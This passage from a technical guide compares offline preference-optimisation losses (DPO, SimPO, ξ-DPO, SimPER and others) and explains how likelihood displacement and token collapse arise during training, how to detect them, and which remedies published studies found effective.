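The best scores were nearly equal, but DPO did worse away from its best settings. DPO's best run won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO's best run, while its 75th-percentile run won 44.3% against SimPO's 75th-percentile run. The researchers call DPO's decline sharp, although three percentage points is a modest change in this kind of win rate. The distribution of scores over the whole grid also favoured LN-DPO and SimPO.

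Part of this difference probably comes from the grids. DPO's best model gave answers averaging 120 tokens. At that length, LN-DPO's β of 1.0 to 3.5 corresponds to about 0.008 to 0.03 in DPO, so four of the five DPO values restrained the model more than any LN-DPO setting did. Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to learn much beyond the SFT model, as an excessive β would cause. They extended each range until results levelled off or varied wildly, but a long plateau of failed runs still lowers a method's 75th percentile.

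The study is good evidence that a developer who picks hyperparameters from the usual range is more likely to get a decent result with LN-DPO or SimPO than with DPO, but weaker evidence that DPO is more sensitive to the same proportional change in β.

### Why SimPO's β and γ are hard to set together

SimPO's loss depends on β(d − γ/β), where d = a_c − a_r is the gap in average per-token log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. The target gap is γ/β, so changing β while holding γ fixed also changes the target.

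| β | γ | Target gap, nats per token | Gap at which the sigmoid weight falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

A developer has to raise β and γ in proportion to sharpen the cut-off without moving the target. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) fixes γ/β at 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which reduces the search to one dimension.

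In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out a further difficulty, which is that changing β has two effects that a developer cannot adjust separately. A pair's weight is βσ(γ − βd), so raising β strengthens the correction of wrongly ranked pairs and weakens the push on pairs that the model already separates well. With γ = 0, going from β = 5 to β = 10 raises the weight from 4.6 to 9.9 at d = −0.5, and lowers it from 0.38 to 0.07 at d = 0.5. The best compromise depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

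An experiment by Fan and colleagues shows how easily β and γ become confounded. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on two kinds of data. When the reward gap between the responses was small, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. When the gap was large, the same change lowered it from 31% to 30%. They attribute the contrast to the data, but they also used a different β for each kind, 2 for the small-gap data and 10 for the large-gap data. At γ = 6, the target gap was therefore 3 nats per token in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The extreme target in the first case could explain the 3% win rate on its own.

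The hyperparameters in *SimPO* also changed a lot when the data did. When Meng and colleagues switched to a stronger reward model to label the pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they raised β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3. But their first search did not try β above 2.5, so 10 might have worked on the old labels too.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough to choose γ. In Meng and colleagues' tests, raising γ kept improving this accuracy, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell.

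### ξ-DPO: a target taken from the data

ξ-DPO replaces SimPO's two settings with one target for a relative gap:

m = (a_c − a_r) / |a_c + a_r|

If the average log-probabilities are −0.8 and −1.2, m is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. Multiplying both by β would leave m unchanged, so β drops out. Log-probabilities cannot be positive, so m always lies between −1 and 1. The method has four steps:

1. Compute m for every preference pair with the initial model. This needs no training.
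2. Set ξ to a high percentile of these values. Fan and colleagues use the 95th if a strong reward model labelled the data, and the 99.9th if a weaker one did.
3. Train with the loss LeakyReLU(ξ − m)². LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so a pair that has passed the target has almost no gradient.
4. Treat the denominator of m as a constant when computing the gradient.

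The one-sided loss is essential. With an ordinary squared error, which pulls pairs back to the target as IPO does, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the starting model's 24.0%.

On four combinations of model and dataset, ξ-DPO scored between 1.9 and 3.3 points higher than SimPO. It was also insensitive to small changes in the percentile. Moving from the 95th to the 90th on data with strong labels lowered the score by 1.1 points, and moving from the 99.9th to the 97th on data with weaker labels lowered it by 0.8.

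Choosing the wrong percentile was much worse. On the Llama-3 data with strong labels, the 99.9th percentile cut the win rate to 19.2% and made the model repeat itself. On the Mistral data with weaker labels, the 95th percentile lowered the win rate by about four points.

Fan and colleagues describe strongly labelled datasets as having small gaps, but a developer cannot reliably identify these datasets from the distribution of m. The 95th percentile of m is 0.35 for the strongly labelled Llama-3 data and 0.33 for the weakly labelled version. The developer must instead judge the quality of the reward model or try both percentiles. They must still choose a learning rate, which Fan and colleagues took from AlphaDPO, with a different value for each model family.

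### SimPER: no settings in the loss

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove every coefficient from the loss:

loss = −exp(a_c) + exp(a_r)

Each exponential is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which is the inverse of its perplexity. The loss lies between −1 and 1 and needs no reference model. If the geometric mean is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss is −0.1.

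The derivative with respect to a_r is exp(a_r), so the downward push on the rejected response weakens as that response becomes less likely. At a typical token probability of 0.04, the push is a tenth as strong as at 0.4. This addresses DPO's tendency to keep lowering the probability of rejected responses without limit. Xiao and colleagues found that chosen responses lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO, and they suggest that this explains SimPER's better results on maths.

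SimPER also lacks a useful property of DPO and SimPO, which concentrate on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It instead weights each response by its current probability, so it barely pushes up a chosen response that is very unlikely under the model, and it keeps pushing on pairs that the model already ranks well. It also has no coefficient for reducing drift, so only the learning rate and the length of training can limit it.

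Reports of SimPER's performance conflict. Xiao and colleagues report a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 32.1% for SimPO. Fan and colleagues retrained SimPER with the learning rate and other training settings they used for ξ-DPO, and got 24.3%, against 30.2% for SimPO. Both teams were promoting their own method. A likely reason for the 13.5-point difference between the SimPER results is that the method still depends on settings outside the loss, such as the learning rate.

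### Twenty variants under the same conditions

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of each loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO and 19 alternatives in a single codebase. The runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on preference pairs built from GSM8K maths problems, with five seeds per loss, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no tuning of individual losses. Vanilla DPO averaged 49.8%. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower.

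The table lists these results alongside tuned results from *SimPO* and Li's results at 7 billion parameters. The flexible score counts correct answers in any format.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, tuned | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K, five seeds | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, strict format | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 52.4% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
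| KTO | 34.1% | 50.5% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 38.2% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

No loss performs best in every setting. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO drops from first to last when the scoring ignores format, so its lead came from better formatting rather than better maths.

SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters is probably due to its settings. Li says the variants used published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas the published recipes start at β = 2. The listed values imply a target gap of 5 nats per token, which would make a typical token in the chosen response about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected response. No pair gets near that gap, so the loss weights every pair almost equally throughout training.

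The finding that nothing beat DPO is also weaker than it sounds. To allow for 19 comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With five seeds per method, a variant with a similar spread would need a true advantage of nearly eight points to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO with a p-value of 0.013, and the study could easily have missed a real gain of that size. Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes scores by only about one point therefore goes beyond the data.

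A software fault adds to the uncertainty, because it gave runs with different seeds the same data order. Of the 20 variants, 12 ended with identical losses on all five seeds. Yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for every variant, which is hard to reconcile with identical training runs. After fixing the fault, Li reran a few methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run by at least 2.4 points. This suggests a real advantage for IPO on this task.

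The study gives good reason not to expect a large improvement in average quality from changing the loss alone. In the tuned chat results, neither IPO nor KTO beat DPO. Outside the training task, the methods Li tested differed by only about half a point on harder maths and on general reasoning.

The study's results cannot be used to rank the losses by ease of tuning, because each loss had only one configuration. A loss that scores 50% at one setting might score 50% or 10% at the next. SimPO's result shows how poorly a loss can perform when its coefficient is on the wrong scale, but the same could happen to LN-DPO with DPO's β.

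### Choosing with only a few runs

A good published starting point is more useful than a loss with fewer settings. With three values for each setting, including the learning rate, a full grid takes 9 runs for DPO, IPO or LN-DPO, 27 for SimPO and 3 for SimPER. Most developers on a small budget cannot complete even 9 runs, so they depend on a published recipe for a similar model and similar data. DPO has the most published recipes. LN-DPO is a sensible alternative when response lengths vary widely or differ from those in the recipe, because its β does not need rescaling for length.

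The other losses suit more particular cases:

- **KTO** is the natural choice when the data contains single responses marked good or bad. With ordinary pairs, the results above give little reason to prefer it.
- **IPO** is worth trying if DPO's margins keep growing over repeated passes, but the search must include sensible targets. Meng and colleagues tried τ from 0.01 to 1.0, or targets of 50 down to 0.5. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* went as low as 0.0007, a target of about 700. DPO at β = 0.01 keeps a substantial gradient up to a margin of about 220, so the narrower range may have held IPO back.
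- **SimPO** has strong chat results and saves memory. Fixing γ/β keeps the search manageable. Much of the saving is also available in DPO by storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.
- **ξ-DPO** needs two runs, one at each recommended percentile, to guard against the wrong choice. So far, the evidence for it comes only from its inventors.
- **SimPER** lets a developer spend the whole budget on the learning rate, which the failed reproduction suggests is necessary.

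If you can only do three runs, trying one loss at three learning rates makes more sense than trying three losses once each. When a loss does badly in its only run, you can't tell whether the loss or the setting was the problem.

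## Detecting and preventing collapse in an offline run

The DPO loss can fall steadily while the model becomes less likely to write the chosen responses. In the table below, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −100 and −110.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, both fall | −120 | −160 | 30 | 0.049 |
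| After training, chosen rises | −95 | −135 | 30 | 0.049 |

When both probabilities fall, the log-ratios are −20 and −50, so Δ is 30 and the loss is −log σ(3), or 0.049. The last row has the same margin and loss, although the chosen response has become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin improves.

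A log-ratio of −20 means the chosen response is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. Over 200 tokens, this is only 0.1 nats per token, so a typical token loses about a tenth of its probability. The model had almost no chance of writing that exact response anyway, so in practice it matters more which tokens gain the lost probability.

### Why both probabilities can fall

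Both responses depend on the same weights, so an update for one also changes the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small gradient-descent step on the DPO loss,

change in chosen ≈ C · (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

change in rejected ≈ C · (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

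where C is the learning rate times the pair's weight, βσ(−βΔ). Suppose ‖g_c‖² is 4, ‖g_r‖² is 9 and g_c·g_r is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by −C and the rejected one by −4C, so the margin grows by 3C while both fall. If the chosen response has the larger gradient instead, both can rise. Yuan and colleagues often found the larger gradient on the rejected side.

The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses overlap most where the responses share words. In a sentiment task with GPT-2 small, training raised the probability of the chosen response when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lowered that probability when both responses continued with the word "sentiment", and lowered it further when they shared a longer ending. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were closely aligned.

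Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the model's internal representations. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of two vectors, its final hidden state and that token's output vector. When the responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected one's. This also raises the logits of other tokens whose output vectors point in that direction.

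For example, suppose each output vector has only one entry: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by (−1) − (−2) = +1. The logit of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 1.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, measured at the point where the chosen token's probability had fallen furthest.

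| Model | Training preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", but also "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", but also "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |

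For longer responses, they measure similarity with the CHES score. This is the dot product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained separately on groups of 512 preference pairs, with scores ranging from low to high. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

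Interference between pairs makes displacement worse. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses had become less likely. They attribute this partly to updates from related responses.

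### Probability squeezed onto likely tokens

Ren and Sutherland describe another cause, the squeezing effect. A step that lowers one token's probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most. The table shows one such step of size 1 on the logits.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Already likely | 60% | 68% |
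| Plausible alternative | 30% | 25% |
| Less likely alternative | 9% | 6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The two alternatives lose probability even though the step did not target them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links this effect to repetitive text and to falling log-probabilities for both the preferred and the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in models that process images and text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses that already have low probability under the model but still produce large, noisy gradients.

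At the first token where the two responses differ, the model predicts both tokens from the same context. Pushing the chosen token up therefore cancels the changes that pushing the rejected token down would make to all the other logits. Squeezing in DPO therefore comes mainly from later positions, where the two responses have different contexts.

It can also happen without likelihood displacement. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the model's original favourite answer also became more likely, although it was not one of the preferred answers.

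A single step does not determine where a run ends. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the answers of a fully trained DPO model and checked whether, at earlier checkpoints, the push against rejected responses made those answers more likely. On prompts like the training data, it did not clearly do so. On related but different prompts, it made the final answers less likely at first and more likely only later. Early in training, the push therefore seems to act more as regularisation than as a guide to the final answers.

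Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe three tendencies in DPO's decline in *3D-Properties*: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing them, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. A small network with four prompts and ten possible responses showed all three. Its chosen responses became more likely at first, then less so as training continued.

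Their mathematical explanation is weaker. They show that the loss has a far larger gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability than the chosen one's, 200 times larger if those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.2. The factor is this large because they measure gradients with respect to probabilities, as Fu and colleagues do in their argument about clipped tokens. In a single softmax, as in the small network, DPO pushes the two responses' logits equally hard in opposite directions.

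### When displacement is harmless

Displacement is harmless when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. In the Llama-3-8B example, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" doesn't change the meaning of the answer. The chosen response may also be only the better of two mediocre answers, in which case the model should shift probability to a response better than either. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

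A fall in the chosen response's probability is more dangerous when that response is already close to ideal, as with a correct proof or a refusal of a harmful request. Razin and colleagues tested this with refusals. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

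DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on unseen prompts. The training included no examples that rewarded helpfulness over safety, so a trade-off between the two can't explain the result.

### Collapse through a shared shift in hidden states

Squeezing concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely, but some collapsed models endlessly repeat a token that originally had almost no probability. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trace this to a shift in the final hidden state that is nearly the same across all positions and prompts, and for both chosen and rejected responses. They call this shift the common-mode offset.

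The main experiments used a ranking loss that compares average per-token log-probabilities without a reference model, like SimPO without its target margin. Most runs started from models without preference training and trained LoRA adapters to rank lists of four responses about driving. Three passes over the 5,383 lists took 504 updates.

After training, Llama-2-7B identified the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of its sampled answers were degenerate. Training had shifted 89% of the probability it took from other tokens to one obscure token, "textt". Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed when one token gains most of the probability taken from others, or when most samples are repetitive, nearly empty or stuck on forms of one word.

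By this definition, 14 of 17 base-model lineages collapsed. Six did so within three passes and three more within nine, but the other five had 18-pass runs, far longer than a normal preference run. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, most samples did not register as degenerate even though most of the released probability had gone to one token. Of the three lineages that did not collapse, Llama-3.2-3B trained for 18 passes and the other two for only nine.

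A ranking loss depends only on differences between responses, so it hardly responds to a change that affects all of them alike. In four collapsed runs, adding the measured offset to the original model lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin by at most 2.7. Four tests then examined whether the offset causes the collapse:

- **Adding the offset to an untrained copy.** The obscure token came to dominate generation on every test prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect.
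- **Separating it from the rest of the change.** The offset alone made the obscure token the top choice at nearly every position in rejected responses. The remaining, position-specific changes rarely did.
- **Hiding it from the loss.** Li and colleagues subtracted the batch's average offset when computing the rejected responses' scores, a step they call centring. Llama-2-7B then no longer collapsed onto one token.
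- **Subtracting it after collapse.** Removing half the offset while the model generated text cut degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Blocking only the obscure token left 22%, because the model switched to another token.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset caused the collapse in the models tested. Li and colleagues repeated the main settings with two more seeds and got the same collapse, but most other results come from one seed.

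The offset determines the top token once the logit advantage it gives a token exceeds the original model's preference for its own top token. Li and colleagues call the advantage divided by the preference the dose. In 510 snapshots from ten collapsing lineages, no single token dominated most rejected positions when the median dose was below 1.

### How the loss and learning rate affect collapse

Li and colleagues call the margin at which a loss's gradient has nearly vanished its "demand". They estimate it as 5/β nats per token for a length-normalised loss, to which SimPO's target margin adds γ/β. For DPO, it is 5/β divided by the response length.

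The table compares losses on UltraFeedback. The runs start from Llama-2-7B unless the first column lists a different starting model. The win rate is how often a reward model scores a model's response above one from its own starting point.

| Loss | Demand | Passes | Median dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 42 | 3 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, LoRA | 2.4 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
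| SimPO, all weights | 2.4 | 9 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, from a Llama-3-8B SFT model | 3.0 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| The same SimPO recipe for longer | 3.0 | 9 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO at its standard setting built up a smaller offset that did not favour any one token, and its answers stayed good after nine passes. The reference model does not explain this, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss still gave 99% degenerate samples.

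Demand explains much of the pattern. But when Li and colleagues ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92, the dose still stayed below 1. Summing log-probabilities must therefore also protect DPO in some other way.

For a given loss and model, runs collapsed at about the same summed learning rate, meaning the total of the learning rates used at each update. Two Llama-2 runs that trained all the weights, with peak rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, collapsed when the sum reached about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. From this, Li and colleagues predicted that a run with a shorter schedule would collapse between updates 200 and 300, and it collapsed at update 250. At an average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the sum reaches the threshold after about 340 updates. This threshold applies to the per-token loss on Llama-2, so it is not a safe limit for DPO.

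### Quality that rises and then falls

A run can damage its model long before the output is obviously broken. In online RLHF, the usual cause is a flawed reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second to imitate it. Optimizing too far for the second model's score eventually lowered the score from the first.

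DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Answer quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew, with consistent trends across the methods and sizes.

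The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Kim and colleagues show that multiplying the probabilities of all the stored responses to a prompt by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The freed probability can go to any other response, good or bad. The KL-regularised objective from which DPO is derived would penalise this shift, but the DPO loss on a finite set of pairs does not.

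Quality can fall within a few passes over the training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO at β = 0.01. The trained model's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first pass, 99.6% became still less likely in each of the next three.

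In the SimPO runs from an SFT model, the win rate fell similarly, from 63% after three passes to 34% after nine, while accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75%. Across 17 runs from Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.78 between this accuracy and the win rate. Ranking accuracy is clearly not enough to show that a model still writes well. The runs used different losses, though, so the correlation does not mean that better ranking always harms a model.

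### What to log and when to stop

Margins are no better as a safeguard, as Pollanen's β sweep also suggested. The table lists signals that can reveal damage the margin hides.

| Signal | How to measure it | Pattern that should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Separately and per token, on fixed held-out pairs | The chosen one keeps falling while sampled answers get worse |
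| KL divergence | On new answers from the current model | KL keeps rising with no gain in answer quality |
| Length | Median length, and the share of answers that are nearly empty or hit the limit | A sudden move towards either extreme |
| Sampled text | Answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint | Repetition spreads, or the win rate falls at two checks in a row |
| Hidden-state offset | Average change in the final hidden state, converted into logits | One unrelated token's advantage keeps growing and nears the original model's preference for its top token |

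A falling chosen log-probability is not enough to justify stopping a run, because displacement can be harmless. A run can also collapse without such a fall. In the driving experiments, Gemma-2-9B's chosen responses became slightly more likely, yet 11 of its 12 saved samples kept repeating forms of "crash". KL must be estimated from newly sampled responses, because log-ratios on stored responses are weak evidence of what the model now writes.

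Repetition counts also miss some failures. After three passes with SimPO, Llama-2-7B produced strings of unrelated words, but only 0.7% of its samples counted as degenerate. Scoring the samples with the starting model can reveal such failures. In the SimPO run that started from an SFT model, the samples' average negative log-probability under the SFT model rose from 1.35 nats per token after three passes to 3.86 after nine. Letting some answers run past their usual length also helps, because the obscure token sometimes dominates the output only after the answer should have ended.

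Measuring the offset takes two checkpoints and a small set of responses (Li and colleagues used 80). In seven of nine collapsing lineages, the token that eventually took over was among the eight that gained most from the offset up to 1,200 updates before the takeover. They checked this only after the runs had finished, and nobody has yet tested it as a warning during training. The takeover took 100 to 300 updates, so saving a checkpoint every 50 to 100 updates would usually leave a healthy model to return to.

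When a run shows one of these stopping patterns, the developer should go back to the last checkpoint that gave good answers. Resuming from there with the same settings will probably lead to the same failure, so the developer also has to change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the loss.

### Likelihood terms

The most common remedy is to combine the preference loss with an SFT loss on the chosen response. The SFT loss keeps raising the likelihood of the chosen response after the DPO gradient has faded. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on Reddit summaries with several losses. The chosen responses became more likely under every loss that explicitly supported them, while both chosen and rejected responses became less likely under DPO.

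The effect of the likelihood term's weight depends on how the software normalises the term. At the start of a DPO run with β = 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.05. A likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.2 to this if the software sums over tokens, but only 0.001 if it averages over 200 tokens.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the penalty subtracts λ times the shortfall in log-probability from βΔ. The shortfall in the opening example is 20 nats, so setting λ = 0.2 lowers the scaled margin from 3 to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31, well above its starting value. However, because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, training can also offset it by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by another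 40 nats.

In ECHO's driving experiments, neither remedy stopped probability from concentrating on one token. The table shows Llama-2-7B after nine passes with the per-token ranking loss.

| Addition to the loss | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | 71% | 2% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| N-DPO, which holds average log-probabilities near the reference | 78% | 18% |
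| Likelihood term, centring and a penalty on the offset's largest logit gains | 20% | 6–12% |

The model with the likelihood term collapsed by Li and colleagues' definition, but only 2% of its samples were degenerate, fewer than with the full offset treatment. The term made the collapse hard to detect by ordinary sampling but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues found that the obscure token can move to positions after the end of the desired answer, where the likelihood term has no effect.

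Answer quality on UltraFeedback depended more on the likelihood term than on controlling the offset. The per-token loss with a likelihood term of weight 1.0 won 64% of comparisons with the starting model, and adding offset control raised this only to 65%. Reducing the term's weight to 0.1 lowered the win rate to 52%, and centring without the term won 20%. DPO won 66–68% without any addition. For a loss that does need an addition, a likelihood term is therefore a sensible first choice, but its weight needs tuning, and the offset still needs monitoring in long runs.

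### Masking shared tokens and weakening the downward push

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss and masked formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, in both responses. Without masking, some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta's explanation is that these tokens appear in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Masking adds almost no computation, but Meta did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

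Yan and colleagues instead reduce how strongly training pushes down rejected responses by giving them a separate, smaller β. With β fixed at 0.1 for chosen responses, quality on a poetry task stopped improving consistently once the β for rejected responses fell below about 0.08. The method therefore adds a hyperparameter whose useful range was narrow in that test, and setting it very low makes training close to SFT.

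### Filtering pairs and refreshing the data

If similar pairs cause the damage, removing them should help. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Normalisation matters because the raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. Filtering prevented the loss of refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell when they kept more.

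Discarding 85–95% of a dataset would be a serious loss for most projects. A smaller dataset also means fewer updates per pass, so anyone using the filter should compare it with a random subset of the same size. For refusals, a less drastic first step is to drop pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, since such pairs tended to have the highest scores.

Another option is to train in rounds, replacing the reference model with the current model and collecting new responses each time. Kim and colleagues argue that this adds better responses to the dataset and provides a training signal in regions the old data did not cover. Replacing the reference model without collecting new responses is riskier. It resets every margin to zero, so the old pairs regain their full initial weight, and β no longer limits the total drift from the SFT model. In the opening example, the new baseline for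 the chosen response would be −120, so DPO-Positive would no longer penalise the fall that had already happened.

Yan and colleagues tested how much fresh responses help on maths problems. The table shows the percentage of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both from the model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
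| Chosen from elsewhere, rejected from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen from the model, rejected from elsewhere | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both from elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Using the model's own responses worked best at both sizes. The ranking of the other sources changed with size, and their responses also differed in quality and style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of freshness. It does show that standard solutions are not automatically good chosen responses for DPO.

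### Bilevel training

Jian and colleagues build SFT into preference training instead of finishing it beforehand. Their method, SPO, updates the main weights to keep the SFT loss near its minimum while LoRA adapters learn the preferences. It also penalises pairs whose rejected response has the larger gradient. Yuan and colleagues' formula implies that if the chosen response's gradient is at least as large as the rejected response's, a small gradient-descent step will not make the chosen response less likely.

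On GSM8K, ordinary DPO lowered the accuracy of an SFT-trained Qwen2.5-0.5B from 44.3% to 35.4%, while SPO raised it to 49.3%. For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 50.5% after SFT, 49.6% after DPO and 54.4% after SPO. Continued SFT can therefore protect a small model, although ordinary DPO did not receive that extra training in this comparison. It makes sense to try a likelihood term first, because it offers much of the same protection with one new weight, whereas SPO adds two penalty weights, an inner-step count and separate learning rates.

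### Other divergences

The remaining approach replaces the KL divergence from which DPO derives. Pipano and colleagues consider penalties of the form

Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(z), where z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises drift from the reference model only on the stored responses. For KL divergence, the penalty uses f(z) = z log z, where z is a response's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference. This function is lowest at z = 0.37. If some other response has at least as high a reward as any stored response, the best model under this objective gives every stored response at most 37% of its reference probability. For χPO, the corresponding limit is 57%.

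Pipano and colleagues therefore require f to have its minimum at z = 1 or above. They prove this condition is necessary to avoid displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(z) = (log z)²/2. It scores each response by (log z)/z instead of DPO's log z and adds no new hyperparameter. The table shows win rates against the starting model in the experiment with Reddit summaries.

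| Passes | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline, but its 51% win rate means it barely improved on the starting model. Part of its stability probably comes from stopping much earlier. Both methods used β = 0.01. At that value, if the chosen response's log-probability stays fixed, SquaredPO assigns 90% probability to the recorded preference once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 4 nats, whereas DPO needs a fall of 220 nats, so DPO had far more room to drift. A fair test would compare them at the same KL divergence, or give DPO a larger β and fewer passes over the data.

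## Searching for settings on a limited budget

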